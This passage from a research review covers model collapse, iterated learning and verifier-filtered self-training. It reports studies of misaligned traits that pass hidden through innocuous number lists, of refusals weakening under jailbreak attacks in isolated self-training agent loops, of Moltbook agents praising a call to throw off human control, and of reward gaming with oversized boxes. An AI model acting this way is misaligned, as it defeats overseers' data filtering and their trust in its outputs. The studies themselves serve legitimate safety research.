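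In the Gaussian case, every real sample helps to estimate the mean and variance, but here only correct labels for the rare examples can fix a mistake about them. Many facts in language are presumably like these rare examples. Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero with any fixed share of real labels. One method compares each label with the previous model's prediction. If they disagree, the label cannot have come from that model, so it must be real. This requires real labels to always be correct and requires knowing exactly what the previous model would have predicted, which is much harder with text from the web.

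### What collapse looks like in language

A bell curve can only move or change width, but text can lose some features while others become more common. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) tracked 17 linguistic features through eleven generations of five small models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. Each model repeatedly wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them, with no human text added. Liu ranked the features by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each one requires in a sentence. The table shows how ten of the features changed between the first and last generations of GPT-2.

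| Feature | Depth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Em-dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −57% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Common measures of complexity rose over the same period. Words became 25% longer, sentences' grammatical trees became 45% deeper, and vocabulary within each 100-word stretch became about 10% more varied. Liu explains that the later sentences chained more phrases but used fewer kinds of construction. As with the overgrown programs in SlopCodeBench, the text became more complicated by some measures without becoming richer.

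To check whether any further training would have the same effect, Liu trained GPT-2 on 3,000 new human texts in each generation instead of its own output. The features hardly changed, and the correlation between depth and decline was 0.04, compared with 0.37 in the self-trained version. This is good evidence that the model's own output caused the changes, although Liu ran the control only on GPT-2.

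Across all five models, depth predicted a feature's decline better than rarity did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23. Finite sampling alone would make rarity the main factor, so this suggests that biases in how models learn and generate text also matter. But the pattern varied a lot between models. In Pythia-1.4B, passives fell by half, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses increased more than eightfold, which Liu attributes to the model shifting to the style of an internet forum. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, surface markers rose by an average of 345% while the average change in deeper structures was close to zero, so deeper structures became less common relative to surface markers but mostly did not disappear.

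GPT-2's result is also weak on its own, since its correlation was not statistically significant and three repeat runs of six generations gave values between 0.09 and 0.18. All 32 prompts were openings of statements, which is probably part of why questions and exclamations nearly disappeared. But the pooled correlation was slightly stronger when Liu excluded those two features.

The growth in connectives and hedges also depended partly on the sampling method. In the main experiment, the model sampled only from the more probable tokens at each step. When Liu removed this restriction for a five-generation run, surface markers fell by about 11% instead of rising, and features at depth 2 fell by 26.5%. With a tighter restriction, nearly every feature declined.

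### Recursion in data and in weights

Liu's models inherited both text and weights from their predecessors. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment with OPT-125m. In one version, called data recursion, every generation trained on text from the previous one but started from the same original weights. The other version added weight recursion, so each generation also continued from the previous generation's weights. Both versions ran for 50 generations on passages of technical documentation, and neither used human text as training targets.

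The researchers gave every generation the same prompts and used a separate, fixed model to turn each response into a list of 384 numbers. Similar responses produce similar lists, so the spread of the lists indicates how varied the responses are. The main measure, the logarithm of the volume implied by this spread, fell by about 151 with data recursion alone and by about 1,537 when the weights carried over too. Divided over the 384 dimensions, these drops mean that the typical squared spread per dimension fell to about 67% of its starting value in the first version and about 2% in the second.

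With both kinds of recursion, the decline sped up sharply around generation 20. The researchers think that early generations lost their less likely responses, which made the next round of text more uniform and eventually removed whole types of response. Repeated phrases also became much more common than with data recursion alone.

The size of the difference is uncertain. A second, more cautious measure fell by 142 with data recursion and by 2 when the weights carried over, the reverse of the order on the first measure. Gu and colleagues explain that this measure allows for a worst case in responses it has not examined, so it can miss a real loss of variety. The version with inherited weights also accumulated 50 generations of training, while each model in the other version had only one. Without a comparison that carries weights forward while training on human text, it is hard to tell how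 much of the extra loss came from prolonged training on a small dataset.

The distinction still helps predict which loops are at risk. Training each new model from scratch on text that includes older models' output involves only data recursion, while repeatedly updating the same weights on the model's own output involves both.

### Avoiding collapse and being open-ended

At best, the Gaussian loop recovers the original bell curve. Its output then fails Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, as the noisy television screen does, because later outputs are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A loop that collapses to a single value also fails, because its output becomes easier to predict. A loop can therefore avoid collapse without making any progress toward open-endedness. Preserving variety probably helps with both, since a system that has lost its rare cases has less to build on.

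The old data that protect the loop from collapse can also slow the spread of new ideas. Turgeman and Tirer assume that the true distribution never changes, but people keep writing new things. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal batches, and from then on a new idea appears in every human text. If all new batches are human, the idea appears in half of the pool's texts once the pool has grown to 200 batches. If half of each new batch is model output that mentions the idea as often as the current pool does, the pool must grow to about 400 batches. If 90% is model output, it must grow to about 102,000.

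## Which traits fade, persist or grow across generations

Models trained on earlier models' outputs can lose accuracy and variety overall, and they can also change in particular traits, such as how often they flatter users or refuse harmful requests. The most developed theory of which traits survive comes from research on human language, which people also learn from earlier learners.

### A chain of learners returns to its prior

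In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of the previous learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible language before hearing any of them. After hearing some sentences d, the learner gives language h the posterior probability

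P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The learner then adopts one language and produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner chooses a language at random according to its posterior probability, the chance that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

Suppose there are two languages. The verb comes last in 90% of sentences in language A and in 10% of sentences in language B. Every learner starts with a prior of 70% for A, then hears two sentences.

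- If the verb comes last in both, the posterior for A is 0.7 × 0.81 / (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01), or 99.5%.
- If it comes last in one, the evidence fits both languages equally well, so A stays at 70%.
- If it comes last in neither, A drops to 2.8%.

A speaker of B produces these outcomes with probabilities of 1%, 18% and 81%, so the next learner adopts A with probability 0.01 × 0.995 + 0.18 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.028, or 15.9%. By the same method, a learner taught by a speaker of A switches to B 6.8% of the time. The chain balances when switches in both directions are equally common, which happens when A's share is 15.9/(15.9 + 6.8), or 70%, the same as its prior probability.

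By contrast, learners who always pick the most probable language choose A whenever the evidence is mixed. The language therefore switches from A to B only if a learner sees two B-like sentences, which has a 1% chance. It switches from B to A if the learner sees at least one A-like sentence, which has a 19% chance. A's share settles at 19/(19 + 1), or 95%.

| Generation | Random choice, first speaker B | Random choice, first speaker A | Most probable, first speaker B | Most probable, first speaker A |
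|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 93% | 19% | 99% |
| 5 | 51% | 78% | 64% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 72% | 85% | 96% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Limit | 70% | 70% | 95% | 95% |

A prior of only 51% for A would lead to the same 95%, so picking the most probable language can turn a slight bias into near-uniformity. But the effect depends on the data. If each learner heard one sentence, these learners would choose whichever language it favored, and the two languages would end up equally common.

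When learners choose at random, the amount of data affects only how fast they approach the prior. The distance from the prior halves about every three generations with two sentences per learner, and about every 20 generations with five. A trait can therefore look stable for a long time while it slowly fades.

The theorem requires that all learners share the same prior and that every language can turn into every other. The second condition would fail if learners always copied both languages perfectly, because the first speaker's language would then last forever. For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior includes inborn preferences and anything else that makes some languages easier to learn than others, such as limits on memory.

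### When transmission creates structure

If the prior favours orderly languages, transmission can create order that was absent from the first data. In an experiment by Kalish and colleagues, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers settled on straight lines in which both quantities rise together, whatever relationship the first person was taught. In experiments by Simon Kirby and colleagues, artificial languages also became more structured over the generations, but only under certain conditions.

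Whether a language becomes more structured as it passes between generations depends on the conditions. Suppose a language has names for nine objects, which are three shapes in three colours. If each object has an unrelated name, a learner who hears only five of the names cannot work out the other four. If each name combines a colour word with a shape word, the language needs only six words, and a learner who knows them can name objects that nobody has named before. Linguists call such a language compositional. A language that uses the same word for everything is even easier to learn, but it is useless for communication. Kirby's group found that transmission alone led to languages of this kind, and that compositional ones emerged when people also had to communicate.

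Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Every generation started from the same original weights, so only the text passed from one to the next. They measured how closely differences in meaning between pairs of sentences matched differences in grammatical form. A higher score means that similar meanings have similar forms.

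| LLaMA-2 chain | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Highly regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Natural text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose and then fell. It also rose slightly when the starting text was already highly regular, so the early gain was probably not just the removal of noise. Keeping a random 70% of passages gave a score of 0.33 at generation 10, about the same as no filter. A larger model chose the best 70% by rating each passage on whether readers could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and how well it survived summarising.

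Guo and colleagues interpret this filter as a counterpart of the need to communicate. But the experiment does not isolate that need, because the larger model was trained on human text and so brought in outside information about what good text looks like. The early gain is also modest, at 0.06.

Other changes were simplifications. The regularity of English word forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as models began writing "wringed" for "wrung" while mostly keeping common forms such as "went". German and Turkish also became more regular. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. Common constructions survived longer than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.73 between log frequency and survival. Frequency was a much weaker predictor in Liu's experiment, which tracked other features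 and also passed weights from one generation to the next.

Transmission therefore creates structure when a compact system helps learners fill gaps in what they have heard and something penalises systems that are too simple to be useful. Even then, a chain of Bayesian learners can only reach languages that have some probability under the prior. Once the chain's distribution over languages matches the prior, it may keep switching between languages, but these changes fluctuate like the daily temperatures in the earlier example and do not build on one another.

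### Most planted traits fade or hold steady

The theory suggests that if every generation starts from the same initial language model, an unusual trait introduced in the first training set should eventually fade, because the initial model serves as the prior.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) finetuned an initial model on a small set of examples of one trait, then trained each later generation on its predecessor's output. They did this for seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which here included giving harmful advice. The "idempotent" in the title describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated, such as rounding a number.

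| Training method | Material | Starting weights | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | Predecessor's replies to requests for advice | Initial model | Trait fades or holds steady |
| Document finetuning | Predecessor's free-form documents | Initial model | Trait fades or holds steady |
| Preference training | Predecessor's replies ranked above the initial model's | Predecessor | Trait grows |
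| Preference training with restarts | Predecessor's replies ranked above the initial model's | Initial model | Trait fades or holds steady |

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if any generation from the fourth onwards scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait. Only 12 of the 270 document-finetuning runs met this threshold. A single high score is enough, so long runs are more likely to meet it because of noise. But a trait that starts above 85 cannot meet it, and slow growth of less than 15 points does not count.

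The rare cases of amplification were fragile. With supervised finetuning, belief in luck grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each generation wrote 30 or 40 new ones. With 26 initial examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Roe and colleagues repeated the luck and flattery runs ten times each from the same first model, changing only the random choices in later generations. Growth recurred in none of the luck runs and five of the flattery runs. When they also retrained the first model, growth did not recur in any of the cases they tested.

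More data preserved traits but did not strengthen them. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 examples, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 generations. This fits the two-language example, where more data per learner slows the return to the prior. However, 20 generations are too few to distinguish a very slow decline from stability.

The exception was preference training that carried the weights forward, in which each round of direct preference optimization made the model more like its predecessor and less like the initial model. Belief in luck and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the most extreme level.

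Restarting each round from the initial model can make a trait fade when it would otherwise grow. Suppose a trait is d points above its level in the initial model, and one round of preference training shifts the model by a fraction k of that gap. If training continues from the predecessor, the shift adds to the existing gap, and d becomes (1 + k)d. With k = 0.5, a gap of 20 points grows to 30 and then 45. If training restarts from the initial model, d becomes kd, so the gap shrinks to 10 and then 5. A restarted loop can still amplify a trait if k exceeds 1, which requires very strong training. Roe and colleagues saw growth in only one restarted set-up, which used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decreased. However, the growth stopped after the second round, which this arithmetic does not explain.

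Amplifying a trait usually made the text worse. When supervised finetuning produced the highest scores for luck, the replies were almost entirely lucky emojis. The misaligned model wrote short, repetitive insults. Such a model would be easy to notice and of little use for generating training data. Preference training partly avoided this problem, because the judge still rated many of the replies as coherent, though the sentences became much shorter. This makes preference training the most worrying method tested, particularly for flattery, which users may reward.

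The experiments used small datasets, single-turn conversations and only 12 test questions per trait. They provide good evidence that training a model on its own output does not automatically strengthen its traits, but weaker evidence about how fast traits grow or fade in full-scale training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In those experiments, a reader could see the trait in the training text. A trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

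In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format, then finetuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no such effect.

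Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student this way. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the training data were correct solutions to school mathematics problems, also filtered for signs of misalignment, the rate was about 8%.

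A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that shows how a small change in the weights changes the model's outputs on some unrelated data. The teacher's outputs on these data then change by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared difference from those outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

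Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the data are about. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, since the same change Δ could have a completely different effect on different weights. It also covers only one small step, whereas real finetuning takes many.

Cloud and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Traits passed between copies of the same model and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights, but not reliably between other pairs of models. The student also had to train on the data, since placing the same lists in its prompt had no effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen.

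In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo later showed that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

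| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. These models are small, and the traits were mostly preferences for animals, so the numbers may not hold for large commercial systems.

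Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the numbers in the training lists with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, the lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

In another set-up, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The teacher's preferences passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Excluding animal names from those probabilities greatly weakened the effect, so part of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names that never appeared in the text.

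The cause of subliminal learning is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may pick up a related trait as well as the teacher's own, such as a preference for a similar colour.

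In a training loop, then, deleting every visible sign of a trait may not remove it, especially if all generations descend from the same initial model. The trait will not necessarily grow, though. These experiments cover a single transfer from teacher to student, and Roe and colleagues found that even openly expressed traits usually failed to grow when the transfer was repeated.

### Safety behaviour in groups that learn only from one another

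If an unwanted trait can survive, a wanted one can also disappear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, cite two studies of this risk. One, by Yan and colleagues, found that experiences stored by a self-improving agent can jointly weaken its safety behaviour. The other makes a much broader claim. In that paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe. Their argument rests on three main assumptions:

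- Isolation: once the loop has started, no information about human safety standards enters it.
- Training only on their own output: in each round, the agents generate a set of samples, perhaps filter them by their own criteria, and train on the rest.
- No gain without examples: if a round's data contain nothing similar to a certain safe behaviour, the probability of that behaviour shrinks on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder.

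Agents that train on each other's mathematics problems may never receive a harmful request, so their training data contain no refusals. If each round of training cuts the probability of refusing such a request by 10%, the probability after 20 rounds is about 12% of its original value.

The conclusion follows for safe behaviours that become too rare to appear in the data, but it depends mostly on the assumption of no gain. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that assumption. Training on the owl-loving teacher's lists greatly increased the student's preference for owls, even though the lists contained no owls. A safe teacher's data might similarly preserve safe behaviour without containing examples of it, at least when teacher and student share a starting point.

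Wang and colleagues also use the data processing inequality to show that an isolated system cannot gain information about human safety standards. But the inequality allows the information to stay the same, and a system can have information about a standard without following it. Their formal result is therefore that isolation typically leads to decline once the agents' output has narrowed, which is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, that safety is "always vanishing".

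To test the idea, the researchers ran two self-improving systems built on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents held discussions and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then attacked the models with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to defeat their refusals. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system lost its resistance to these attacks more slowly, but its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell more steeply.

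Both declines are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that isolation caused them. Finetuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless and come from outside. Separating the two causes would have required a comparison group trained for just as long on human-written problems, like the control Liu used for language features. The initial score of 3.6 also means the attacks already worked fairly well before the loop had changed much.

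The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there added to a fictional lobster religion, praised a call to throw off human control, and joked along when one of them posted a secret access key. These are selected conversations rather than measurements over time. They show agents going along with one another, but not that any model's weights had changed. Moltbook was also not fully isolated, since one example began with a post that the researchers attribute to a user.

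## What changes when outputs are checked before training

In most of the loops described so far, each model trains on whatever the previous one wrote. Developers can instead check the output and train only on what passes. The verifier can be a program that runs code against tests, a proof checker, or a model that grades answers. A good verifier can turn a loop that loses accuracy into one that gains it. How much accuracy improves depends on which mistakes the verifier lets through and whether it has information the model lacks.

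### Keeping the answers that pass

Filtered self-training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. The verifier accepts some and rejects the rest.
3. Developers finetune the model on the accepted answers.
4. The new model writes the next set of answers.

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 70% of the 270 accepted answers are right. The table shows the results for other verifiers.

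| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted out of 1,000 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 270 | 70% |
| 50% | 1% | 108 | 93% |
| 80% | 40% | 480 | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 600 | 20% |

The share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The odds of a right answer start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. The first verifier multiplies them by 95/10, which raises the odds to 2.375, so about 70% of the accepted answers are right. A verifier that rejects half the right answers can do better if it also rejects nearly all the wrong ones, although it leaves less to train on.

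If each new model is as accurate as the set it trained on, and the verifier's mistakes are random, accuracy soon approaches 100%. But a verifier may make the same mistake every time. Suppose one kind of wrong answer always passes and all others fail, and this kind makes up 10% of the wrong answers at the start. After the first round, every remaining wrong answer is of that kind. The verifier then accepts all the wrong answers but only 95% of the right ones, so accuracy falls.

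| Round | Random mistakes | Same mistake every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The two loops look identical after one round.

### Why a model can learn from its own checks

A model that checks its own answers may improve even though it receives no new information, because checking an answer can take less work than producing one. Solving a sudoku may require a long search, whereas checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers.

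*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap. It is the average score of the answers after filtering minus the average before. In the first example above, the gap is 70 − 20 = 50 points. One round of training improves the model by at least the gap, minus any accuracy it loses in imitating the accepted answers.

Song and colleagues had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and grade them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps near or below zero. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The gap also varied by task, as in these results for two sizes of the model Qwen-2.

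| Task | Model size (weights) | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that has never learned a fact usually can't recognise a correct answer about it, so self-checking hardly helps with trivia. The sudoku results show that a task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check.

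The gains also stopped quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Part of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from their learning to put answers in the required format.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains such gains as sharpening, or shifting a model towards the responses it already rates most highly. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to a whole response. Suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Three endings are equally likely after A, so each of those complete responses has a probability of 20%. Only one ending can follow B, so that response has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most probable token at each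 step produces a response that begins with A, although the most probable complete response begins with B.

With long responses, finding the most probable one can be infeasible, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. The model can therefore write many responses, keep the most probable and train on it. One version of sharpening aims for the probabilities

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

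Here π(y) is the old probability of response y, r(y) is its rating, and a smaller β changes the probabilities more. If the rating is log π(y) and β is 1, the formula squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. The response that begins with B then rises from 40% to 57%, or to 91% if β is 1/4. A response with zero probability stays at zero.

Sharpening thus makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. It adds no information but makes existing information easier to use. It improves accuracy only where the model tends to rate correct responses higher, which Huang and colleagues found that models often do. Across six tasks and seven models, picking the most probable of 50 responses was usually more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step.

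### Whether models learn to solve new problems

An outside verifier might allow more than sharpening. The main example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, to test whether training on checked outputs expands the range of problems a model can solve. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In this example with two problems, training nearly triples the model's first-try accuracy but leaves it unable to solve one of the problems.

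| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with few tries, but the original models overtook them with many. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. The original models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

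One objection to pass@k is that it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that training helps at every k if only answers with correct reasoning count. But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

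Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 falls. Training typically uses about eight tries per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already nearly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

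Chen and colleagues also found that after training, the model could solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these gains may still be sharpening, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

The next table compares their results on a mathematics test with those of two other experiments. The first row comes from *What Broke & Why* and the last from *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026). Each experiment used different problems.

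| Model and training | First try | At least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% in 64 tries |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% in 256 tries |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, focused on unsolved problems | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% in 256 tries |
| OLMo-2-1B | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% in 256 tries |

Bangera and Gupta interpret their result as sharpening, because the original model could already solve almost every problem and its internal signals of reasoning errors did not become clearer. By the usual pass@k test, though, the result is a small extension of the range of problems the model could solve. The focused method from Chen and colleagues clearly extended that range on only one of four benchmarks, a hard 30-problem mathematics competition, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems.

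The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretrained model. When the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1.

Common training methods learn nothing from a problem if every try fails, because they compare each try's reward with the group average. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the learner a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the learner's ability, then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the original models', whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.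 The gain came partly from outside information, as in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

Sharpening can let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for it before, even if it learns no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it has about a 0.4% chance of solving the problem in 256 tries. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will almost certainly solve it in as many tries.

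Standard training therefore seems mostly to make a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, often while making it worse at those it solved more rarely. There is reasonably good evidence that training can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but these gains are small unless a stronger model helps. All these experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

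### An exact result for a simple model

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies filtering in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d quantities. The model estimates the weights from n real examples, so its predictions have a typical error of about √(d/n). It then answers m new questions, with random noise of size σ added to each answer. A perfect verifier accepts answers within δ of the truth, and the next model learns from the accepted answers.

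A verifier can make noise in a model's answers useful for training. Without one, the model's original error remains and the noise adds to it. Suppose the true answer is 10, the model predicts 12, and the verifier accepts answers between 9 and 11. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every answer lies between 11.7 and 12.3, so none pass. If the standard deviation is 5, about 15% pass. Those answers are spread almost evenly across the accepted range and average about 10.03, so training on them removes nearly all of the model's error.

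The table shows how one round works when training updates all the weights.

| Relative sizes | Effect of one round |
|---|---|
| Threshold δ above the model's error | Helps if δ is well below the noise |
| δ below the error, error below the noise | Removes most of the old error if δ is well below the noise |
| δ below the noise, noise below the error | Reduces the old error, but fewer and less varied examples pass |
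| Noise below δ, δ below the error | Leaves most of the old error |

In the last two cases, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handled well. One round helps most when the threshold is small compared with the noise and enough varied examples still pass. If training updates only some of the weights, errors in the others can make the total error rise again as the threshold tightens. Sheen and Zhou also tested the method on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and intermediate thresholds and noise levels worked best.

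Repeated rounds remove the original error quickly but cannot go below a floor. With a tight enough threshold and enough samples, the expected squared error after T rounds is at most

(2(δ/σ)⁴/9)ᵀ × initial squared error + C × dδσ/m

where C is a constant. If δ is a tenth of σ, the first term shrinks by a factor of 45,000 each round. The second term comes from the randomness of each round's samples. Extra rounds do not reduce it, but generating more answers per round does. A loose threshold makes progress much slower. If δ is ten times σ, halving the original error takes on the order of 100 rounds or more.

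This loop gets close to the truth without new human-written answers, but only because its verifier checks outputs against the truth in every round, without error.

### Shared errors, gamed rewards and narrow selection

Models tend to overrate their own work. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Over repeated rounds, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is correct) rose at small k but fell at large k. The researchers suggest that models fail to recognise rare right answers and settle on wrong ones.

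Combining different checks helps somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three grading methods had gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points when used separately, and the gap was 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Song and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks as the model writing the answers gets stronger, because its mistakes are harder to detect. A verifier that works well early in a loop may therefore become less useful as the model improves.

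Training can also reward behaviour that its designers did not intend. In *RemoteZero* (2026), Yao, Liu and colleagues trained a model to draw a box around the part of an aerial image that suits a request, such as a site for resettling earthquake victims. A verifier checks whether the area in the box fits the request. Larger boxes are more likely to include something suitable, so rewarding the model for passing this check can favour boxes that are too big. Adding a penalty for size raised test accuracy from 65.9% to 71.3%. The model still matched the correct outlines less closely than one trained on human-drawn boxes, probably because the verifier checks what a box contains more than where its edges should be.

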